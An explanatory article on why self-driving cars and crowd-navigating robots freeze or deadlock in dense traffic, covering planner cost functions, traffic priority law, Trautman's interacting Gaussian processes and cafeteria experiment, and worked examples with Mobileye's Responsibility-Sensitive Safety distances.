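# Why self-driving cars freeze or deadlock in dense traffic, and how planners try to avoid it

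## How a self-driving car decides when to go

A self-driving car sets its speed and steering from what its cameras, radar and laser sensors detect. For much of a journey, this means staying in its lane and keeping its distance from other vehicles. At merges and junctions, two vehicles need the same piece of road, and one has to go first. Human drivers settle the order partly by following traffic rules and partly by making small movements that get others to give way. A car whose software only applies the rules, or only tries to stay out of everyone's path, can stop there and stay stopped while human drivers get through.

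In an early case from 2009, a Google test car could not get through a four-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, according to Rear View Safety's *Google’s Driverless Cars Run Into Problem*, a repost of a New York Times report. The car kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward, as people do at such junctions to find out what the others will do. Google had programmed the car to stay still while anything else was moving, according to Autoblog.

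Bilger (2013), in *Auto Correct*, a New Yorker article about Google's project, reported that the Google car lost its place in line at junctions because it waited for the crossing to clear. Most drivers nose in while the previous car is still crossing. Sebastian Thrun, the computer scientist who led the project, told Bilger that "the nudging is a kind of communication", and that lane changes work the same way (quoted in Wei, *Adventures in teaching self-driving cars*). A driver starts to pull into a gap between two cars, and the driver behind the gap either drops back to let the car in or moves up to refuse. This is a form of probing, a small, reversible move made to see whether someone else will yield.

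By late 2015, Google had programmed its cars to inch forward at four-way stops to signal that they were going next, as Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* reported. This fixed one manoeuvre at one kind of junction, but the underlying difficulty lies in how the software decides whether to move.

### Sensing, predicting, planning, acting

Engineers usually divide the software into stages that run in a loop. The first stage turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. The second predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part II* (2023), a survey of the field, separates model-based prediction methods, which forecast behaviours such as a lane change or a left turn, from data-driven ones, mostly neural networks trained on recorded traffic. The planner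 is the software that uses the object list and the forecasts to choose the next few seconds of movement for the ego vehicle, the engineers' term for the self-driving car itself. Controllers then turn the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The car repeats the whole loop many times a second with new data, so it carries out only the first moments of each plan before the next one replaces it. During a long wait at a junction, the car is repeatedly deciding not to go yet.

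How does a planner choose? One common method is to generate many candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, then throw some out and score the rest. A hard constraint throws candidates out. It is a condition that a plan must meet whatever it costs in time or comfort, for example that the ego vehicle never comes within a set distance of another car's predicted position. A cost only counts against a candidate, and the planner can trade it against other costs. In a simple version the planner looks for the trajectory τ with the lowest total

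J(τ) = w₁ · delay + w₂ · discomfort + w₃ · closeness to other vehicles

among all trajectories that meet every hard constraint. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are numbers that engineers choose, and they fix how much discomfort or closeness the planner will accept to save a second.

An example with invented numbers shows how making a requirement a hard constraint instead of a penalty can change what the car does. Suppose a car at a merge can enter a gap with 4 metres to spare behind it or wait for a later one, and its planner picks the option with the lower total penalty. Entering scores 2 for delay and 5 for closeness, 7 in all. Waiting scores 10, all for delay, so the car enters. If the engineers make 5 metres of clearance a hard constraint, the planner discards the first option before scoring it, and the car waits. It would wait even if the delay scored 1,000, whereas a long enough delay would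 outweigh a closeness penalty.

Traffic law can enter a planner in this form. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German junction rules into formulas that a computer can check against a trajectory. Their formulas for giving way share one structure: where another vehicle has priority, the ego vehicle must either not endanger it or not be inside the junction. They also put numbers on "endanger". In their tests, an ego vehicle in the area where the two paths cross broke the condition in two cases:

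- the other car was within 15 metres behind it and braking at 1 metre per second squared or harder, which is mild braking;
- the other car would reach that area within one second.

The ego vehicle also had to leave half a second after the other car had cleared the area.

A car can satisfy such a formula by never entering the junction, because the formula sets no limit on the wait. If engineers make it a hard constraint, only the planner's costs can favour moving, and the constraint always overrides them. Some approaches fall between hard constraints and costs. Maierhofer and colleagues point to "rulebooks", which rank traffic rules so that a planner can break the lower-ranked of two rules when it cannot satisfy both.

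### What the priority rules settle

A priority rule determines which of two road users must let the other go first. At an all-way stop, the kind of junction where the Google car got stuck, NHTSA, the United States road-safety agency, teaches drivers to apply these rules in order: the first vehicle to stop goes first; if two arrive together, the one farther to the right goes; if they face each other and one is turning left, the one going straight goes. "When in Doubt, Bail Out" overrides these rules, and means that a driver who feels unsafe should let the others go, even with the right of way. This is sound advice for people, because their doubts pass. But a planner that calculates some risk in every forward move would need a threshold for doubt, which the advice doesn't provide.

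The first test also assumes that drivers stop at stop signs. Maierhofer and colleagues applied their stop-sign formula, which requires a three-second standstill, to recorded traffic from two German junctions. About 90 per cent of vehicles complied, which they consider low because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign. Some drivers rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it.

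Much of Europe relies on a priority rule with no compulsory stop. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty that many national codes follow, requires drivers in countries that keep to the right to give way at ordinary junctions to vehicles from their right. Germany's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013) applies the same rule, known as "right before left", at junctions where no sign sets another order. It also requires drivers who must wait to make this clear in good time by how they drive, especially by keeping to a moderate speed, which is close to Thrun's point.

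At a merge, the car already in the lane has priority. The DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers entering traffic to yield to vehicles already there and never to assume that others will give them the right of way. Germany makes an exception when a lane ends, and drivers in the continuing lane must then let merging cars in alternately, just before the road narrows.

### What the rules leave to the drivers

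Each of these rules compares two vehicles. Under the all-way-stop provision in the California Vehicle Code (*2024 California Code*), when two vehicles enter at the same time from different roads, the one on the left must yield. When four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so the rule requires all four to wait. Maierhofer and colleagues acknowledge that in some countries nobody can determine the right of way in this case. According to a German driving-school text, 123fahrschule's *Lernbuch Lektion 5 Grundregel Vorfahrt und Verkehrsregelungen* (2023), in practice one driver has to give up priority and signal this clearly by hand to the car on the left. The StVO requires drivers to waive priority when the situation demands it, but others may rely on a waiver only after reaching an understanding with the driver giving way.

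Austria's Supreme Court took a similar position on two cars that have both stopped at a junction. It held that neither has priority, because the statutory rule applies to moving vehicles and no provision determines who may start first (OGH, 1977). The drivers can settle who goes first only by communicating with each other, and if neither tries to, they share the blame equally. The court added in 1981 that stopping at a junction counts as giving up priority. A car that stops there out of caution therefore loses any priority it had and may create a situation the statute does not cover.

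The ways human drivers communicate are hard for self-driving cars to copy. Drivers traditionally use eye contact, according to the ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?*, which summarizes the New York Times report on Google's cars. John Lee of the University of Wisconsin told the Times that drivers "make agreements about who has the right of way" on the fly, and he wondered where an autonomous vehicle's eyes would be. A car without a driver can still signal by moving, which is why Google had its cars inch forward.

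A driver entering a full lane must give way to the traffic already in it, but does not necessarily have to wait until that traffic thins. The Vienna convention defines giving way as not moving off where this might force other drivers to change speed or direction *abruptly*. This definition allows a merge that makes the driver behind lift off the accelerator, but not one that makes them brake hard. The convention gives no figure for how much braking counts as abrupt. Maierhofer and colleagues chose their threshold of 1 metre per second squared themselves, and it applies to junctions.

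California law leaves a similar judgement to a driver entering from a stop sign. Another section of the vehicle code, in the *2023 California Code*, requires the driver to yield until they can proceed "with reasonable safety". Approaching drivers must then yield to the entering car. The entering driver therefore decides when priority changes, and the other drivers learn of it mainly from seeing the car move.

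In 2014, Raj Rajkumar's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a self-driving Cadillac to members of Congress. To head for the Pentagon, the car had to merge onto Interstate 395 and cross three lanes within about 140 metres. Insurance Journal reported that the car's sensors detected the surrounding traffic, but its software could not rely on drivers making room. The human minder took over and completed the manoeuvre, which showed that it was possible in that traffic.

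### Freezing, deadlock and gridlock

Three kinds of standstill look alike from the pavement and have different causes.

Freezing involves a single vehicle, which stays put because its planner rejects every forward move even though a workable one exists. The Google car of 2009 froze at a junction it could not enter while the drivers around it kept going through. Autoblog describes another case, in which a cyclist at a four-way stop balanced on the pedals without putting a foot down. The bicycle rocked slightly back and forth, which was enough to hold a Google car in place even though the car had the right of way. Driverless taxis have since stopped in traffic for other reasons.

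A deadlock occurs when two or more vehicles each wait for another in a closed circle, so none can move. The standard example is four cars arriving together at a right-before-left junction, where each must yield to the car on its right. If all four planners treat this rule as a hard constraint, the cars will wait indefinitely even though the junction is empty. They could all get through if one car waived its right of way.

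Ordinary gridlock starts when drivers enter a junction on a green light without room to leave on the far side. The light changes, and their cars block the cross traffic. When this happens at several neighbouring junctions, the queues block each other, as they did in New York when the 2003 blackout put out the traffic lights. Drivers stuck in the middle can't clear the gridlock by driving more assertively, because they have no road to move into. They can only prevent it by waiting before they enter. The Vienna Convention and Germany's StVO both require this, forbidding drivers to enter a junction if they would have to stop in it, even on green. A planner therefore needs some caution about entering junctions, and removing all of it to prevent freezing would cause gridlock instead.

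### The moving-obstacle assumption

The planner checks whether a candidate trajectory meets its constraints using the prediction stage's forecasts of where other vehicles will be. The simplest approach is to make the moving-obstacle assumption, which is that other drivers will follow their predicted paths whatever the ego vehicle does. The forecast may be wrong, or may give several possible paths with a probability for each, but under this assumption the ego vehicle's actions don't change it.

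Engineers had a practical reason to separate prediction from planning. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), many systems still predict first and plan afterwards, and the separation "simplifies system design and modular evaluation". One team can build the prediction stage and test it on recorded traffic, comparing each forecast with what the recorded driver did next. Another can give the planner a fixed set of forecasts and check that its trajectories stay clear of them. When a simulated drive goes wrong, the engineers can check whether the forecast or the plan was at fault.

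If the planner does not treat its forecast of other drivers as fixed, prediction and planning depend on each other. Whether the self-driving car should pull into a gap depends on whether the driver behind the gap will slow down, which in turn depends on whether the car pulls in. A recording cannot resolve this, because it shows only how the driver responded to the traffic that day. Treating the forecast as fixed avoids this circularity, but roboticists have since proved that forecasting everyone independently can leave a planner in a dense crowd with no path it will accept.

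## Why predicting others independently leaves no safe path

The proof comes from research on robots that move among pedestrians. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem, in which a scene becomes so complex that the planner rejects every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops. Trautman's doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), also applies the term to needless evasive manoeuvres and sets out the mathematics in full.

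At the time, many researchers blamed imprecise forecasts and tried to make them more precise. Trautman and Krause argued that the robot would get stuck even with a perfect forecast, because the forecast left out how people would respond to the robot. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) cited several studies that had reproduced the problem, and *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots, still traces freezing to planners that do not model how people make room.

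### What the planner minimises

The planner in Trautman's analysis looks for the robot path with the lowest expected cost:

J(f_R | z) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) df

- f_R is a candidate path for the robot, meaning its position at each time step up to some horizon.
- f₁ to fₙ are the paths of the n people around it, and f is shorthand for all of them together.
- z is everything the sensors have measured so far.
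- p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) is the forecast. It gives a probability density for each combination of paths, given the measurements.
- c is the cost of one combination: the length of the robot's path plus penalties for colliding with anyone.
- The integral averages that cost over all combinations, weighting each by its probability.

The robot's path f_R appears in the cost c but not in the forecast p, so the forecast for everyone else stays the same whichever path the planner considers. This is the moving-obstacle assumption in mathematical form. A forecast that includes how people avoid one another still has this defect if it leaves out how they avoid the robot.

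### Forecasts spread with time

Many planners forecast with a Kalman filter, a method that estimates an object's position and speed together with the uncertainty in both. Each prediction step adds uncertainty, and a forecast grows less certain with every step because there are no measurements of the future to reduce it. Trautman notes that the prediction soon carries little information unless the model of each person's motion is very accurate.

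In an example with invented numbers, an ego vehicle 4.5 metres long is trying to merge into a 9.5-metre gap between two cars travelling at the same speed. The planner's estimate of each car's speed has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, so its forecast of each car's position 3 seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 3 metres. To be reasonably safe, the planner avoids every position within two standard deviations of the forecast. It must therefore allow for the front car being 6 metres further back than expected and the rear car 6 metres further forward. These allowances total 12 metres, so the forecast contains no gap, although the real gap may still be 9.5 metres long. The allowances grow by 4 metres per second, so the ego vehicle no longer fits after 1.25 seconds.

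Part of this comes from treating the two cars separately, since both errors rarely reach their extremes together. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap's length after 3 seconds is about 4.2 metres, and the chance that the gap has become too short for the ego vehicle is about 12 per cent. The true chance is probably lower still, because separate forecasts ignore the tendency of a driver who follows another to match their speed. This makes the two cars move together, so the gap changes less than either position does.

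Trautman reviews two ways researchers tried to control the spread. Some built more detailed models of how individuals move. Others, notably Du Toit and Burdick, held the uncertainty at the level of sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would get fresh measurements before it reached the people. In the example, holding the standard deviation at 0.5 metres would leave 7.5 metres of clear road, enough for the car to enter. Trautman accepts that this works when the crowd is sparse enough.

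### Perfect prediction does not remove the problem

To show that uncertainty is not the main cause, Trautman removes it. Suppose the planner knows exactly which path each person will take, and call these paths f₁* to fₙ*. The forecast then puts all its probability on one combination, and the integral reduces to a single term:

J(f_R) = c(f_R, f₁*, …, fₙ*)

The robot has to find a way between predicted paths that don't change in response to what it does. If people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, the forecast doesn't include them moving apart to let it through. The robot has to go round them even if they would have made room, and it stops if it can't.

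According to the thesis, the lowest achievable cost "increases without bound" as the number of people n in a fixed area increases. This requires more assumptions than the thesis states. Adding a person can't lower the cost, because collision penalties are never negative, but it doesn't always raise the cost either. For example, someone who walks behind the robot adds nothing. The minimum rises only if the additional people's paths cover space that the robot could use. It rises without limit only if penalties add up, so that a path through twenty people has a higher cost than a path through ten. With one fixed penalty for any collision, the cost would level off. On a real floor, n also can't grow forever, because people take up room.

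The thesis then argues that an uncertain forecast can only give a higher cost than perfect knowledge. For an expected cost, this is true on average but not in every case. Suppose people are about to block a doorway, but the forecast gives this a probability of one half. The planner then counts only half the penalty for going through, so its expected cost may be lower than with perfect knowledge.

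The conclusion still holds, because freezing doesn't require an infinite cost. A planner stops as soon as every forward path costs more than waiting or breaks a hard constraint. The 2010 paper made a more modest argument, on a page reproduced in Trautman and Patel's conference slides. The average cost with perfect knowledge of the future is a lower bound on the cost of any plan, and in a dense crowd this bound "can still be prohibitively expensive". If the robot is stuck even with complete knowledge of the others' paths, better forecasts of those paths will not get it moving.

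"Perfect prediction" here, however, means only knowing one set of paths that stays the same whatever the robot does. If people make room for a robot, no such set exists, because their paths depend on whether it advances or waits. A planner that used the paths people would take if the robot advanced would find the way clear. The robot gets stuck when its planner assumes people will move as if the robot weren't there.

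Trautman tested whether a planner could predict such openings, using video of pedestrians outside a university building at ETH Zurich. In each of ten runs, two planners received the same start and goal as a recorded pedestrian who had walked through an oncoming crowd. The planner that did not model cooperation took paths about 6 per cent longer than the pedestrian's on average, usually round the outside of the crowd. The one that modelled cooperation took paths about 2 per cent shorter. The people in the video had already made room for the pedestrian and could not react to a robot, so the test cannot show whether they would have made room for one. It does show that ignoring cooperation can lead to a modest detour when there is space around the crowd.

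A planner can also make that detour early enough to avoid getting stuck. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) had their robot predict where pedestrians would soon close off its route and steer away from that zone in advance, without assuming that anyone would cooperate. They reported over 80 per cent less freezing than with earlier methods. They aimed to reduce freezing in moderately dense crowds, of up to about one person per square metre, and acknowledge that beyond a certain density it is hard to avoid freezing completely without human cooperation.

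Planning without prediction would be worse. In simulations reported in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a planner that used only people's current positions reached its goal in 18 per cent of dense scenes, and most of its failures there were collisions. Using predicted motion lengthened the average path in dense scenes from 14.4 to 18.8 metres but kept the robot out of people's way.

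### Three models of who gives way

Trautman compares three probability models for the robot and the crowd. They differ in who has to make room.

- p(f | z) forecasts the others from the measurements alone. The others have priority, and the robot must fit in around them.
- p(f | z, f_R) forecasts the others given the robot's path as well. In the version that Trautman describes, everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses, so the robot has priority.
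- p(f_R, f | z) is a joint distribution over everyone's paths, including the robot's. The robot counts as one more member of the crowd, and nobody has priority.

The first model has the advantage that the robot's safety doesn't depend on others cooperating. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, calls this approach a known cause of freezing in dense crowds but still uses it, and plans the robot's motion without assuming that others will help avoid a collision.

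Trautman rejects the second model because it assumes that the robot can fully control the crowd, which would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. That objection applies to assuming that everyone yields, which the formula p(f | z, f_R) doesn't require. A forecast of this form could assign a 70 per cent chance that a driver will yield if the ego vehicle edges forward, and some car planners use it this way.

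The second and third models are also closer than they look, since the rules of probability let any joint distribution be split into two parts:

p(f_R, f | z) = p(f | z, f_R) · p(f_R | z)

A joint model therefore already forecasts how the others will respond to the robot. Trautman's method is distinctive because it searches for the most probable combination of paths for everyone, including the robot, which then follows its own path from that combination.

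### How interacting Gaussian processes work

The method that Trautman and Krause proposed is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case over the paths that a person might walk, with a most likely path and a spread around it. The method first gives each person a separate distribution based on measurements of that person alone. The robot gets one too, and its destination counts as a measurement of where its path ends. The method then multiplies these distributions together with an interaction term, ψ:

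p(f_R, f | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f) · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f₁ | z₁) · … · p(fₙ | zₙ)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term is itself a product, with one factor for each pair of individuals at each time step:

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the factor penalises closeness. Trautman set h to the closest distance at which pedestrians pass each other and α to between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would occupy the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.87 if they are 2h apart. A near-collision at any time step makes a combination of paths very unlikely, so most of the probability goes to combinations in which the people and the robot bend around each other.

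Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot and a person approach each other head-on. Considered separately, each has an 80 per cent chance of going straight and a 20 per cent chance of stepping to their own right, and one such step puts 2h between them. If the two forecasts are combined as independent, the most likely outcome, at 64 per cent, is that both go straight and collide. With the interaction term, the probability of that outcome falls to 2 per cent. There is then an 86 per cent chance that only one steps aside, split equally between the robot and the person, and a 12 per cent chance that both do.

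The tie at 43 per cent resembles two people in a corridor dodging the same way. Further measurements break it. If the person keeps coming straight on, the probability that they will continue to do so may rise from 0.8 to 0.98. The combination in which the robot steps aside then has a probability of 87 per cent, against 7 per cent for the one in which the person does, so the robot gives way. The interaction term hasn't changed, but the forecast for the person alone now gives a detour almost no probability, so the data can outweigh expected cooperation.

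The spread of a forecast closed the gap in the merging example, but it is useful in this model because it lets a person's path bend. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, Trautman (2017) calls this spread flexibility, meaning a person's willingness to depart from their intended path. But a person whose path is hard to predict may not be willing to yield, and Trautman and Patel concede that their model of flexibility is "impoverished".

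Other researchers questioned the interaction term. Vemula, Muelling and Oh argued in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) that hand-crafted functions of distance capture only simple interactions and fail in complex crowds, and they modelled everyone's joint paths differently. Trautman and Patel later made a related argument that tuning constants such as h to one set of recordings builds in an amount of flexibility that the people observed may not have.

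Computation is a further obstacle. Trautman estimates that covering all the joint possibilities by random sampling takes on the order of 2²ⁿᵀ samples for n people and T time steps, or about 10³⁰ for five people and ten steps. Practical versions have to consider far fewer combinations and may miss the good ones.

The method also follows the most probable combination without weighing how bad the less probable ones would be. That omission matters more for a car than for a slow robot.

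### The cafeteria experiment

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested whether people would make room for a robot in Caltech's Chandler dining hall at lunchtime. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports 488 runs over about three months. In each run, the robot had to travel 6 metres across a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Because an early version was easy to overlook, the team gave the robot a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Ceiling cameras tracked the diners, and the planners received data on the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

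The team compared four planners with people steering by remote control.

| Planner | How it treated people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | Forecast each person's path and expected no response | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | Expected cooperation; one known goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Multi-goal version | Expected cooperation; several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |
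| Reactive | Drove straight ahead and adjusted only its speed | 80 | None, by design |
| Remote control | A person steered | 85 | None, by definition |

A run counted as unsafe if the operator had to stop the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other.

The single-goal cooperative planner did better than the noncooperative one despite its cruder model of where each person was heading. Trautman and colleagues concluded that modelling cooperation matters more than modelling individuals well, which fits the argument about perfect prediction.

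The paper's headline comparison overstates how much less safe the noncooperative planner was. It was unsafe more than three times as often as the multi-goal planner, but it was also tested more often in dense crowds. The four densest bands of the published results contain 46 per cent of the noncooperative runs, against 19 per cent of the multi-goal runs. Applying the multi-goal planner's unsafe rate in each band to the noncooperative planner's mix of densities gives an overall rate of about 32 per cent. On that basis, the noncooperative planner would be unsafe about twice as often, which is still a large difference.

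Neither planner was reliably safe in the densest crowds. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in more than half of its runs at densities of 0.3 people per square metre and above. The multi-goal planner was unsafe in fewer than 30 per cent of its runs at densities up to 0.65, but all five of its runs in the two densest bands were unsafe. The paper describes it as comparable to human operators at densities near one person per square metre, but this can only refer to how quickly it crossed the room when it completed a run.

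Most of the noncooperative robot's failures came from creeping along the walls to stay away from people, which it could not steer precisely enough to do safely. The reactive robot behaved more like a self-driving car that freezes. It predicted people's movements half a second ahead, about the time it needed to stop, and chose the highest speed that looked safe. Above 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin. But its failure doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring cooperation, because it also could not steer around people.

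Standing still made the problem worse. Diners couldn't tell whether a stationary robot had broken down or was waiting for them. According to Caltech, passers-by generally ignored a robot that moved purposefully, but when it paused, a crowd could gather and keep it from moving again. The multi-goal robot kept turning in place while it searched for a path, which showed people that it was still trying to go somewhere.

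The design has other weaknesses. Trautman, whose own method was being tested, also decided when a run had become unsafe, and he walked within a few metres of the robot during each run. The authors acknowledge that his presence probably influenced the crowd, though they tried to keep it the same for every planner. They attempted around 800 runs to obtain the 488. They also counted unsafe runs but didn't measure how much of the time each robot stood still. More recent work, such as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), records both collisions and the share of time a robot is almost stationary.

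Simulation would avoid some of these difficulties, but simulated people can make room for the robot too readily. Trautman and Patel found that one version of their planner had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17 per cent of runs against recorded pedestrians. Recorded pedestrians have the opposite problem, because they never make room for the robot.

### From pedestrians to cars

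The flaw in the objective also occurs in traffic when a car's planner forecasts other drivers without considering how its own path will affect them. Lanes, the law and speed change the flaw's effects, and the percentages and density thresholds from the cafeteria don't apply to traffic.

A robot on an open floor can go round a group of people, as it did in most of the detours in Trautman's tests. But a car at the end of a merging lane can only enter between two other cars, and those two are enough to block it if the gap is too short. Lanes make forecasting easier in one respect, because drivers seldom move sideways without changing lane. For the same reason, a driver who wants to make room has to do it mainly by changing speed, so whether the gap opens often depends on whether one driver speeds up or slows down.

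Traffic law gives some drivers priority over others, but the joint model treats both parties as equals. Its interaction term depends only on distance, so it has the same value whichever of the two steps aside. This is reasonable in a cafeteria. At a merge, the driver already in the lane has priority, although the Vienna convention lets the entering driver make the other change speed slightly. A joint model for cars would therefore have to make the car without priority more likely to yield, while leaving some probability that the other driver slows down.

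The faster a car is moving, the less it can rely on new measurements to correct a wrong guess. The cafeteria robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second and could stop in half a second, within 15 centimetres, so it could approach someone expecting them to make room and still stop in time if they didn't. A car at 50 kilometres per hour that brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 16 metres and 2.3 seconds to stop, not counting any delay before the brakes act. By the time it is clear that another driver won't yield, the car may be unable to stop in time. At walking pace a car can still edge forward and watch, as Google's cars came to do at four-way stops. At higher speeds its planner needs spare distance in case the other driver doesn't yield, which can rule out a gap even when the planner predicts that it will be open.

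## The gap that a safety rule demands

Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has a formula for how much distance a car needs in case another driver doesn't yield. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of mathematical rules for safe distances and for who is responsible in a crash. They start from the fact that no car can rule out every collision. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay parked. RSS therefore aims only to guarantee that the ego vehicle never causes a crash. It takes from tort law the duty of care, which is the obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, and expresses it as five common-sense rules:

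1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not move into another car's lane recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The rest of the paper turns these into conditions on positions and speeds. According to Hasuo's introduction for logicians, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a car can check such a condition instantly because it depends only on present values, yet the condition guarantees safety from then on.

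### The safe distance and the required response

The formula for rule 1 covers a reasonable worst case for two cars in one lane. The front car brakes hard. The driver behind has not noticed yet and speeds up for a moment, then brakes less hard. The distance between the cars must be at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
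- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking.
- a is the hardest that the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car must then apply. Hasuo treats it as firm but comfortable braking.
- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the response time. The third is the rear car's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

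When the cars are closer than *d*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous, and the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, but must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must stay stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study of RSS, explains that a car at a safe distance can accelerate or brake freely within its limits.

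The ban on starting is part of the proof that the rear car never hits the front one. If a safe distance becomes unsafe, the rear car's response ends either at a safe distance or at a standstill, without a collision in between. A stationary car can't run into anyone until it starts, and it may start only at a safe distance, so the same argument applies again from that moment.

The ban could hold up a car that has stopped close behind a broken-down van. With a response time of 1 second, a = 2 and b_min = 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 1.5 metres of free road before it may pull forward to steer round the van. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, it needs only 14 centimetres. In a queue, the car in front usually drives off, which removes the problem. The ban applies to the car behind, so it does not stop an ego vehicle from moving into someone else's path, which Rule 2 forbids.

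### One merge, worked through

Suppose traffic is moving at 5 m/s (18 km/h) with gaps of 9.5 metres. The ego vehicle is 5 metres long and is stopped at the end of the adjacent lane. It would enter so slowly that its speed counts as zero. The response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the minimum braking is 4 m/s² and the maximum braking is 8 m/s².

Under rule 2, two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this definition. A separate formula for the safe sideways distance assumes that both cars veer towards each other during the response time and then stop moving sideways, with a small margin left between them. The waiting ego vehicle is close to the traffic lengthwise but still at a safe distance sideways.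 If it moves across, the sideways distance becomes unsafe, and the proper response is to stop moving across. It can therefore enter the lane only where its lengthwise distances to both neighbours are safe, as calculated with the formula for rule 1.

Where two routes merge at a slip road or junction, RSS uses separate definitions that account for priority. A car without priority may enter as long as the car with priority can stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected this allowance to be crucial in dense traffic. For this merge, those definitions give the same distances.

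For the car behind the gap, v_r is 5 and v_f, the ego vehicle's speed, is 0:

d = 5 + 1 + 7²/8 − 0 = 12.125 metres

For the car ahead, the ego vehicle is the rear car, so v_r is 0 and v_f is 5:

d = 0 + 1 + 2²/8 − 5²/16 = −0.06 metres, which counts as 0

Adding the ego vehicle's length brings the required gap to 17.1 metres, but the available gap is 9.5 metres. If all the gaps in the lane are alike, RSS rules out every one. A planner that treats RSS as a hard constraint then keeps the car at the end of its lane until the traffic thins or another vehicle makes room.

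Other assumptions give shorter gaps, but none as short as 9.5 metres.

| Change to the example | Distance needed behind | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 m | 17.1 m |
| Rear driver brakes at 8 m/s² or harder | 9.1 m | 14.1 m |
| Rear driver doesn't speed up before braking | 8.1 m | 13.1 m |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds | 5.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Rear driver has already slowed to 2 m/s | 5.0 m | 10.0 m |
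| Ego vehicle enters at 5 m/s | 10.6 m | 26.1 m |

Matching the speed of the traffic makes things worse, because the ego vehicle then needs 10.6 metres in front of it as well. The human drivers are already breaking the rule, since at 5 metres per second each should be 10.6 metres behind the next car but is 9.5 metres behind. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to driver-assistance systems, offers its mathematical guarantees for when everyone complies, but a self-driving car joining a full lane can't count on that.

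Whether the ego vehicle could safely enter the 9.5-metre gap anyway depends on how soon the driver behind responds. Suppose it enters right behind the front car, leaving 4.5 metres behind it, and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A driver who has seen it coming and responds at once needs to brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared, which is hardly more than lifting off the accelerator. If the driver takes a second to respond, only half a metre is left by then, and the driver must brake at 7 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop, to avoid a collision. Human drivers manage such merges because they signal, watch each other and start to adjust early. The RSS formula always allows for the full response time, even when the driver behind is plainly paying attention.

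The ego vehicle can merge if the driver behind makes room. Suppose this driver starts to slow about 15 metres before reaching the ego vehicle, at 1 metre per second squared, the same mild rate that Maierhofer and colleagues used as their threshold at junctions. The gap widens as the car in front pulls away, and the rear car needs less distance as it slows. After a little over two seconds, the gap and the required distance are both about 11.8 metres, and RSS permits the merge. By the time the rear car has slowed to 2 metres per second, the gap has grown to 14 metres and RSS requires only 10.

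### What the RSS authors did about over-caution

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to produce agile driving, because a car that drives too defensively confuses people and blocks traffic. They describe a car that tries never to affect other road users as an example of a valid but useless interpretation. To change lanes, it would need a gap it could enter even if everyone else carried on as before. They write that this would be "over-cautious" in most societies.

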